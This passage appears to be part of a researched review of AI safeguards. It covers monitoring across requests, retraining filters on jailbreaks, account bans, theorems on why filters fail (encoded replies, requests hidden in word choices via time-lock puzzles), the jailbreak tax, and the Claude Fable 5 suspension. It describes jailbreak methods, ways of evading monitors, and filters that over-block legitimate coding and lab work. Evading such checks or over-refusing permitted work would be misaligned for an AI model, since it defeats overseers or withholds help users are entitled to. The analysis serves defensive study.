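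*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested monitoring across requests on cyberattacks that a program had split into harmless-looking tasks across many accounts. An ordinary monitor that sees one conversation at a time caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

In their system, an ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then turns the request and its context into a vector and adds it to the group of past requests with the most similar vectors, or starts a new group if none is close. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score above 0.9, and a group is reviewed once its scores total 1.5.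 Five requests scoring 0.4 each, sent from five accounts, would all pass separately, but together they total 2.0, so the group would be reviewed.

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false-alarm rates of about 2% to 3%, compared with 75% for the ordinary monitor. The system also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

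The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and on a real service attacks would make up far less than 1% of conversations. The false-alarm rate is also about 30 times the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's system flags queries, though the two aren't directly comparable because the false-alarm rate is measured per conversation.

Six red teamers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The system was not designed to catch ordinary jailbreaks, but it caught repeated attempts at them because the red teamers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. A search like AISI's should be detectable in the same way, although Brown and colleagues did not test one. The red teamers also found ways to keep related requests out of the same group, and ambiguous requests that stayed in a group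 too long caused false alarms. The researchers revised the system to reduce both problems. It could still treat members of a laboratory as one attacker if they ask related questions from separate accounts.

Looking further back within a single conversation seems to help less. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the share of requests flagged rose over the first few thousand tokens of a conversation and then levelled off. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up suspicion turn by turn, which missed 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, or 88%. Such a monitor works only if each turn of an attack looks more suspicious than ordinary conversation, but many attacks consist of polite requests.

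Detecting an attack early matters as much as detecting it accurately. If the provider catches the search for a jailbreak while it is running, the attacker may never get one that works. Once the search has succeeded, the jailbreak causes few blocks, based on Zhu and colleagues' figures, and other people can use it. If the attacker prepares the attack on a stand-in system, as in McKenzie and colleagues' test, where such an attack succeeded 33% of the time, the provider has no search to detect.

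*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about companies that copy a rival's model by training on its answers. It concludes that existing monitoring across requests probably detects attacks only after the fact. It treats real-time detection as an open problem, partly because attackers use many accounts in different places.

### Retraining on newly found jailbreaks

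A provider that detects a new jailbreak can retrain its filter to block similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes in *Rapid Response*. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each for other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a filter on the variants and harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that it refused as often as before.

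Averaged over three guarded models, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions that it had not trained on. Most of the benefit came from the variants. Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it trained on all the variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, although the training and test conversations both came from WildChat.

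The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so no attacker was searching for a way around the new filter. Peng and colleagues also assume that the provider finds a jailbreak before it does much harm. They consider the approach better suited to harms that require a long series of answers than to harms that a single answer can cause.

Later studies support the need for retraining. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that jailbreaks change fairly slowly, but that a fixed detector eventually stops working. The security company Sangfor retrains its commercial filter, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Its staff collect new techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, and write up each one with at least 30 examples. One program generates training data from these, and another checks it. Cunningham and colleagues note that activation probes are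 quick to train, so a developer can test several new versions at once.

Attackers can also exploit retraining by influencing what the filter learns from. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies attacks that plant misleading examples in the training data to make the filter either block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

Retraining also can't remove the weakness behind AISI's result. A filter can learn to block the jailbreaks a search has found, but the attacker can run the search again on the new filter. AISI therefore doubts that better classifiers will be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed countermeasures specific to the attack and continue to test them with AISI.

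### Bounties, account checks and bans

Bug bounties give providers examples of attacks to retrain on before malicious users find them. Unlike Anthropic's programs, OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. However, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI periodically runs private programs on particular harms, such as biological risks. Monitoring across requests depends on suspensions and bans, and the public program does accept reports of ways to get around them.

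With bans, attackers lose more from each failed attempt, but the provider has to decide whom to ban. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of biological research on Claude that it considered potentially dangerous. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes how Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models by hiding their location. Anthropic banned offending accounts, blocked proxy networks, and limited suspicious accounts to older, less capable models.

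The intent behind such requests is hard to establish. Dnews reports in *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* that Anthropic did not claim the scientists meant to build weapons, only that all of them had tried to get around its restrictions. The virologist Kristian Andersen told the journal *Science* that many if not all of the experiments were basic biology. Tom's Guide adds in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions.

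Verifying identity in advance would spare some scientists these disputes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts test prompts into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer. A monitor could likewise tolerate more blocked requests from a verified virologist's account than from an anonymous one. This would make the verified account more valuable to steal, so the provider would still need to monitor it.

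### Models with public weights

All of these measures depend on the provider running the model. When someone runs a downloaded copy, no provider can see the requests, count the blocks or close the account. A company that hosts an open model can filter and monitor its own customers, but it can't stop anyone from running a separate copy. The developer also can't retrain or recall copies that people have already downloaded. The remaining protection is whatever training built into the weights, such as circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, and an attacker can test that protection privately for as long as they like.

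Public filters can also help attackers jailbreak closed services. An attacker can build a stand-in from open filters and develop jailbreaks against it. McKenzie and colleagues tested this version of their attack and showed that some of these jailbreaks can work on a system the attacker has never queried. The more closely a company's filter resembles a public one, the better this method is likely to work.

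## What theory says about the limits of filtering

AISI's doubts about classifiers concern one kind of attack. Three groups of computer scientists have proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, no filter or training can rule out every harmful answer. The assumptions matter because the theorems cover every possible input, while a developer needs to stop attacks that real people can carry out.

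### Programs and secret codes

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with text that contains computer programs. A filter that blocks malicious programs has to determine what a program does, however its code is written. No filter can do this perfectly, because of Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that if some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

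A perfect filter for malicious programs cannot exist, because it could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For any program Q, one can build a new program that runs Q harmlessly in isolation and then, if Q finishes, does something malicious. The new program is malicious exactly when Q finishes, so classifying it correctly would reveal whether Q finishes.

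Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and inputs. They cite antivirus software as evidence that the task is hard in practice too. The theorem does not rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter would raise more false alarms. Because the theorem is about programs, it also does not show that recognizing written instructions for a chemical weapon is undecidable.

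Their other proof covers replies of limited length, so it is closer to real systems. It assumes that the model can put its reply into any reversible code, and that a coded reply counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can decode it. Suppose a filter checks only replies, and allows some texts but forbids others. For any allowed text, there is a code that swaps it with a forbidden one. The reply doesn't show whether the user has that code, so the filter must forbid the allowed text as well. This applies to every allowed text, so the filter must either forbid everything or allow everything.

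This holds only if the filter has to exclude every conceivable code. A real filter judges a reply by its most likely meaning, and a bread recipe is almost never a coded weapon recipe. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, so the instruction appears in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover a filter that checks the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They add that a prompt could define the code with a program so complicated that a filter would have to run it to find out what it does. A filter can still refuse any request to reply in a code it can't read, but it would then also refuse the few users who have honest reasons for such requests.

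### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

Even a filter that judges every conversation correctly can fail when an attacker spreads a request over several conversations. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that ordinary software also uses. Someone who knows how they fit together can ask for each one separately, without any single conversation containing anything forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues point to an early version of the idea in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots that may not harm people poison someone together by each performing an act that looks innocent.

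Even a filter that allows only two replies can let a forbidden text through. If one reply stands for 0 and the other for 1, each conversation can carry one bit of the text. At eight bits per character, a text of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations. A filter on replies alone therefore cannot prevent every leak unless it allows only one reply. This example is a poor guide to practical attacks, because a filter on prompts could refuse the instructions, and monitoring across accounts could detect thousands of nearly identical requests.

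The more important limit is how much the attacker must already know. Every forbidden text consists of letters, which any filter allows, but the letters help only someone who already knows the text. A chemist who has a plan and lacks a few details could gain a lot from harmless answers. A novice who needs the plan would gain less, unless the model also explains how the parts fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues think is possible. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users. Brown and colleagues took this approach when they built a system that groups related requests across accounts.

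### A request the filter has no time to read

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that it must, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model and would need a safeguard of its own. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for that model, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

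The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve. The standard one asks for

solution = r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after each division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Without the primes, the solver is believed to need all t squarings, one after another, so extra processors don't help. The person who set the puzzle can take a shortcut by computing e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n.

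In a toy version, p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. If t were a billion and n had about 600 digits, the solver would need a billion squarings and the setter roughly 3,000 multiplications.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. Until someone solves the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then hides these bits in an innocent prompt written by a language model. The model normally chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, but here the hidden bits determine the choices. If two words are equally likely, for example, a 0 selects one and a 1 selects the other. The result looks like any other innocent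 prompt from that model. The guarded model recovers the bits from the word choices, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A fast filter that could spot such prompts could also tell an unsolved puzzle from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

The proof assumes a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues call this behavior contrived, and the theorem does not show that any existing model has it. But they argue that weaknesses that once looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. They also prove versions in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key, and in these even a filter with far more computing time than the model fails. Such models resemble the backdoored ones in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. These results should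 worry a company that deploys a model from an untrusted supplier more than a developer that filters its own model.

The model in the main proof also answers in plain text, which a filter on replies could read. For filters on replies, Ball and colleagues prove that every model has a counterpart, about as fast, whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. But in this proof, a reply counts as harmful because it contains a hidden puzzle that neither the model nor the filter can solve in time. Ball and colleagues have in mind harms that are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Weapon instructions are different because a novice has to be able to read and follow them, so a filter that reads the same text has the same chance to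 understand it, unless the user has a key that the filter lacks.

A filter that rewrites suspicious prompts can fail too. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark hidden in a text can survive a given kind of editing, so can a hidden request.

"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". This is broader than its theorems, which show only that every fast external filter fails for some models. The conclusion also leaves out activation probes, which reuse the guarded model's own computation. In the model used in the proof, the decoded request would have to appear somewhere in that computation, though a simple probe might not find it.

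### Behavior that training makes rare

Refusal training, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training all try to make harmful answers unlikely without an external filter. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that making a behavior unlikely is not enough to stop prompts from eliciting it. The paper treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight. Training lowers α, but a prompt can raise the badly behaved source's weight again because the model adapts to its context.

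The prompt in the proof consists of sentences typical of the bad source. Each sentence makes that source a more likely explanation of the text. The number β is a lower bound on how strongly an average sentence favors the bad source. After n sentences, roughly,

odds of the bad source = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn).

For Llama models and two behaviors, agreeableness and anti-immigration views, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. The table uses β = 5 and log(1/α) values of 18 and 30.

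| Sentences in the prompt | Bad source's weight if it starts at 1 in 66 million | If it starts at 1 in 11 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Training that made the behavior about 160,000 times rarer would cost the attacker only two or three more sentences. The full theorem states that a prompt of

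(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behavior within ε of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1. No positive value of α is small enough to prevent this.

Other precautions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't change the conclusion. If the developer adds standing instructions to behave well, the required length grows in proportion to those instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals make harmful behavior less likely again, so the attacker has to write more. Choosing the best of many replies helps little. With β = 5, choosing from 1,000 replies adds only about 1.4 sentences to the required length.

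Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract the bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The fitted curve predicted that the model would switch to bad behavior after about three sentences, close to what they observed. Standing instructions delayed the switch by about one sentence. They estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without refusal training. They conjecture from this that refusal training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out.

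Expressing an unpleasant opinion is much easier than explaining a laboratory procedure, so the sentence counts may not apply to a forbidden technical field. The prompts in the proof also consist of openly bad text, which a prompt filter should recognize. The theorem is therefore a good argument for adding a filter to refusal training, because an attacker then has to get a disguised request past the filter and still get a useful answer from the model.

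### The price of a disguise

A disguise can make the model worse at the task. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's GPQA score from 74.2%. One lowered it to 32.3%, leaving about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other lowered it to 49%, leaving about 49% of that advantage.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss for eight existing jailbreaks. Judging a real weapon recipe takes an expert, so they used questions with known answers, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They used system prompts or fine-tuning to make models refuse these questions, then applied the jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. As a control, they reworded the same problems with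 harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns.

They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (unrestricted accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / unrestricted accuracy,

and count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. By this formula, the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of 56% and 34%.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost under an attack, varied widely. PAIR, which rewrites prompts until one works, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%. An unrestricted model solved 93.9% of these problems, so a 91% tax would leave it solving about 8%. Many-shot prompts, which contain a long series of examples, reduced the model's accuracy only slightly but succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biosecurity questions in one setting. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the similar program TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the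 largest tax was 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the jailbreak tax and an attack's success rate, the model's size or the difficulty of the questions, so a developer can't count on more capable models or harder subjects to increase the tax. Their attacks also had to overcome only refusals, not a trained classifier. AISI's automated attack got past a trained classifier, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests it reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The tax therefore mainly affects people who use crude disguises, and it could disappear for a novice who obtains a better one.

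### Many steps in a row

A modest drop in the chance of success at each step can make a long process much less likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer. At that rate, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers in a row would get them all 0.6% of the time (0.6^10) if the steps were independent.

Their own model also counts partial answers as helping the attacker. In that model, the attacker has about a 7% chance of finishing ten steps, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model, which is only an eightfold reduction. For 50 steps, they report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. The reduction in the average chance is smaller, about 36,000-fold, because a few lucky attackers who get more detailed answers than usual raise the average.

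The model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody tries again. The next table shows how much these assumptions affect the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step. The chance on a first try averages 60% in every row.

| Assumption | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 0.6% | 8 in a trillion |
| Half of attackers succeed at 90% of steps, half at 30% | 17% | 0.26% |
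| One strategy works at every step for 60% of attackers and at none for the rest | 60% | 60% |
| Independent steps, two tries each | 17% | 0.016% |
| Independent steps, three tries each | 52% | 3.7% |
| Independent steps, five tries each | 90% | 60% |
| Unlimited tries, but one step in ten always fails | 35% | 0.5% |

The third row describes a universal jailbreak. The average success rate per question is the same as in the first row, but a longer process no longer gives more protection. A success rate averaged over many questions and attackers is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

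Retries help the attacker almost as much if each new attempt has an independent chance of success. But if some questions stay blocked however the attacker words them, as in the last row, a long process remains hard to finish. A provider that counts blocks could also notice the retries. If every failure in the independent case is a block, an attacker who keeps trying until all 50 steps succeed will be blocked about 33 times on average.

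Retrying works only when the attacker can tell that an attempt failed. A refusal is obvious, but a novice may not recognize a wrong answer. Suppose an attack always gets an answer, but the answer is correct only 66% as often as an unguarded model's, the ratio of 49% to 74.2% in the milder of the two tests on Claude Opus 4. If errors are independent and the attacker never notices them, the chance that ten answers are all correct falls to 1.6% of the unguarded model's. If the answers were correct 95% as often, that figure would be 60%.

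## How the choice of forbidden category affects robustness

An attacker's chance of getting each answer, which the calculations about long processes take as given, depends partly on what the developer forbids. Developers have found it easier to stop models from giving out information about chemical and biological weapons than to stop them from helping with hacking, and better filters would remove only part of the difference.

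### A test with one forbidden topic

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model becomes easy to defend when the developer wants to forbid only one thing. They tried to stop language models from helping anyone make a bomb without impairing the models' other abilities.

A reply counted as harmful only if it contained accurate technical details that the user had not supplied and that went well beyond a basic encyclopedia description. The prompt and reply together also had to be enough for a middle-school student to build a device that could easily kill someone. The definition excluded guns, nuclear weapons, and devices that kill by fire or poison.

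The researchers graded the replies themselves. If a program had done the grading, a defender could have used the same program as a filter and passed the test. They could not read every reply, so in some tests they discarded those with very few or suspiciously many bomb-related words and read a sample of the rest. Some of their attack success rates are therefore lower bounds.

Wang and colleagues limited each attack to $2,000 worth of queries. The attacker could read the instructions given to the model and to any classifier, and could see the probabilities that each assigned to possible words, but could not see the weights. Customers of a commercial service usually know less than this, so a defense that passed the test would probably work in practice.

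They tested seven commercial models that had only refusal training, three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on 3,725 known jailbreaks, five existing classifiers, and a classifier of their own. For the models, they measured the attack success rate. For the classifiers, they lowered each one's threshold until the classifier caught every successful jailbreak, then measured the share of everyday requests it would refuse. They considered a classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%. The table gives the range within each group, in percent.

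| Defense | Measure | Published jailbreaks | PAIR | Hand-written questions | Text that misleads the classifier | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven refusal-trained models | Attack success | 0–6.5 | 0–2.1 | 20–100 | – | 0–100 |
| Three fine-tuned models | Attack success | 0 | 0 | 10–60 | – | 0–97 |
| Five existing classifiers | Everyday requests refused | 0 | 0–6.5 | 0.2–96 | 31–100 | 23–100 |
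| The researchers' classifier | Everyday requests refused | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every defense failed at least one test. The published jailbreaks did little against most models, but all ten models answered at least some hand-written questions about one unusual type of device. The researchers graded only ten replies per model, so the rate at which each model answered is a rough estimate. Fine-tuning on known jailbreaks did not help much, probably because the training examples did not resemble these questions. The device fits the definition of a bomb, so even a narrowly defined category can include cases that the developer's training data did not cover.

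The best existing classifier, a prompted version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, caught every reply about the unusual device while refusing only 0.24% of everyday requests. But it failed completely on the text designed to mislead classifiers. The researchers suggest that a more capable classifier has new weaknesses because it is better at following instructions hidden in the text it classifies.

Their own classifier also used GPT-4o. It read the prompt and reply together and worked through a checklist, and a separate program blocked the exchange if any answer indicated danger or the output departed from the expected format. Visitors to a public web page made more than 3,000 attempts to beat it and found six successful attacks, about one in 500. The researchers used these to improve the classifier's instructions. It then withstood thousands of automated attempts, but one of 321 published jailbreaks still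 got past it every time. All five existing classifiers caught that jailbreak. The 100% in the table overstates the failure, because this classifier has no adjustable threshold and could catch the last jailbreak only by refusing everything.

Wang and colleagues found that narrowing the category was not enough to make the defenses of 2024 robust, though most of those defenses were not built for this topic. They did not run the same tests on a broad category, so their results do not show how much narrowing helped. They expected that fine-tuning their classifier would make it more robust. Three of them also worked on the constitutional classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described a month later, which were models fine-tuned for a single field.

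### What makes a category hard to defend

A developer can filter a subject more strictly if few people ask about it. If 1% of a service's requests come close to the forbidden subject, a filter that wrongly blocks a tenth of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. If 25% come close, as they might for a filter on hacking in a service that many programmers use, the filter can wrongly block only one in 250 of them for the same increase.

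It also matters how much the legitimate requests resemble the forbidden ones. Suppose a classifier scores every request near the subject, and the scores of legitimate requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of forbidden requests follow the same curve, shifted upward by 3 if the two kinds of request are easy to tell apart and by 1.5 if they overlap heavily. The operator sets the threshold so that false alarms make up 0.1% of all traffic. The share of forbidden requests that the filter misses is then

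missed = Φ(threshold − shift),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Share of traffic near the subject | Shift | Legitimate nearby requests blocked | Threshold | Forbidden requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 10% | 1.28 | 4% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 10% | 1.28 | 41% |
| 25% | 3 | 0.4% | 2.65 | 36% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.4% | 2.65 | 88% |

The filter refuses the same share of ordinary traffic in every row, but it misses 4% of forbidden requests when the subject is rare and distinctive and 88% when the subject is common and overlaps with legitimate work. A jailbreak would lower the scores of forbidden requests, so the miss rates under attack would be higher. In the first row, the filter also blocks one in ten people with a legitimate interest in the subject, which barely affects the overall refusal rate.

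Chemical weapons are close to the first row for most users but closer to the second for chemists, whose questions the first-generation constitutional classifier blocked far more often than general traffic. The ten questions in the 2024 bounty program also varied widely in difficulty, and Sharma and colleagues do not explain why. Many of the best reports relied on rewording questions to sound innocent, so the easier questions may have been the ones easiest to pass off as ordinary science.

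For some subjects, whether an answer is harmful depends mostly on its content. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever reads it, and almost nobody has a good reason to ask a chatbot for one. A constitution can therefore define the forbidden category with little reference to the user, as Anthropic's did by starting from the chemicals listed in a treaty.

For hacking, the harm often depends on the user's purpose. A specialist hired to break into a company's network and report its weak points uses the same methods as a criminal. According to Anthropic, only the context, meaning who does the work and whether they have permission, shows which of the two is legitimate. If the owner of a program and a thief send identical requests about it, the classifier gives them identical scores. The shift in the calculation above is then zero, and no improvement in the classifier can separate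 the two.

Much of biology lies between these cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wants to build a weapon can use this overlap to present dangerous work as ordinary research.

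### Weapons knowledge and hacking in deployed models

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 allows a comparison within one company. OpenAI rates the model's ability as High, the second-highest level of its risk framework, both for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking, and uses the same two-tier monitor design for both. The table shows the share of high-risk test cases that the monitor caught.

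| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Checking the reply | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Whole system | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The system missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. The whole system caught 5.1 percentage points more of the biology cases than checking the reply alone, but only 0.8 points more of the cybersecurity cases, so in cybersecurity the prompt check found hardly anything that the reply check had missed. One would expect this if many harmful requests for hacking help look legitimate from start to finish.

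OpenAI built both test sets from deliberately difficult cases, including borderline ones. The figures are not success rates against attackers or rates for live traffic. The two sets may not be equally difficult, so some of the gap could come from the choice of examples.

OpenAI also sets different limits in the two fields. In cybersecurity, it allows education, debugging and human-directed searches for software flaws. It forbids building malware for indiscriminate use, long searches for flaws that the model carries out by itself, and linked attacks on other people's live systems. Whether a request is allowed therefore depends partly on its scale, who directs the work and who owns the target. In biology, the monitor also blocks some help with legitimate laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

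The card confirms secondhand reports that the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. It adds that these jailbreaks appeared not to reduce the model's ability on public hacking tests. Unlike a real attacker, the experts could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

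OpenAI's account of these tests covers only cybersecurity, so it does not show whether the biology safeguards would have held. AISI has broken other biology safeguards, both by hand and with its automated search.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 GPU. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a jailbreak tax of 0.7% by the formula of Nikolić and colleagues. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks in the first round of testing and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

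The 0% figure applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about. The human experts had better information than the automated search and found new jailbreaks in each round, so the search result is weak evidence of what a well-informed team could do. The search does show that a universal jailbreak for hacking can work without the loss of hacking ability that a crude disguise would cause.

OpenAI responded partly by blocking more activity. It estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this hinders legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

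### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, both of which were unavailable three days later. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations for defending software.

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's filters would block many legitimate requests. It describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, and says that it made this margin much wider than in any earlier release. In effect, it accepted a much lower threshold for blocking so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

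On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the government did not specify the security concern in its letter.

The order followed the report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to find software flaws. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. *Suspending Fable 5 access* reports that an administration official told the news site Axios that the Commerce Department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official added that the government had already failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release.

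Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said that the method amounted to asking the model to fix the flaws in a particular codebase, and that other companies' models could do the same.

The main independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had advised the government on cybersecurity. Anthropic had asked her to review the Amazon report. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

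Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass of the safeguards. She wrote that software defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain the repair and write a test for it, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defense. In an interview with The Atlantic that Willison quotes, she called it "the model working as intended".

Her description of the work as defensive is fair, but the concern remains. Kahn notes that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in someone else's code. A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the flaw, so it could also be a starting point for an attack. In the Amazon report, one of the model's outputs did show how to exploit a flaw. Whether this was a jailbreak depends on whether the safeguards were supposed to stop a kind of request or a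 kind of result.

The better argument against the order is that the technique gave attackers very little they did not already have. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

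Much of this evidence comes from one side, since Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the reviewer, although Moussouris said it was not paying her. She wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so her colleagues who signed the letter were relying on general knowledge. The government did not publish its own analysis with the order. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse.

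The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. Its benefit is less clear, because the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws according to Anthropic's tests. The classifier may still matter for harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find, but the Amazon report contained none.

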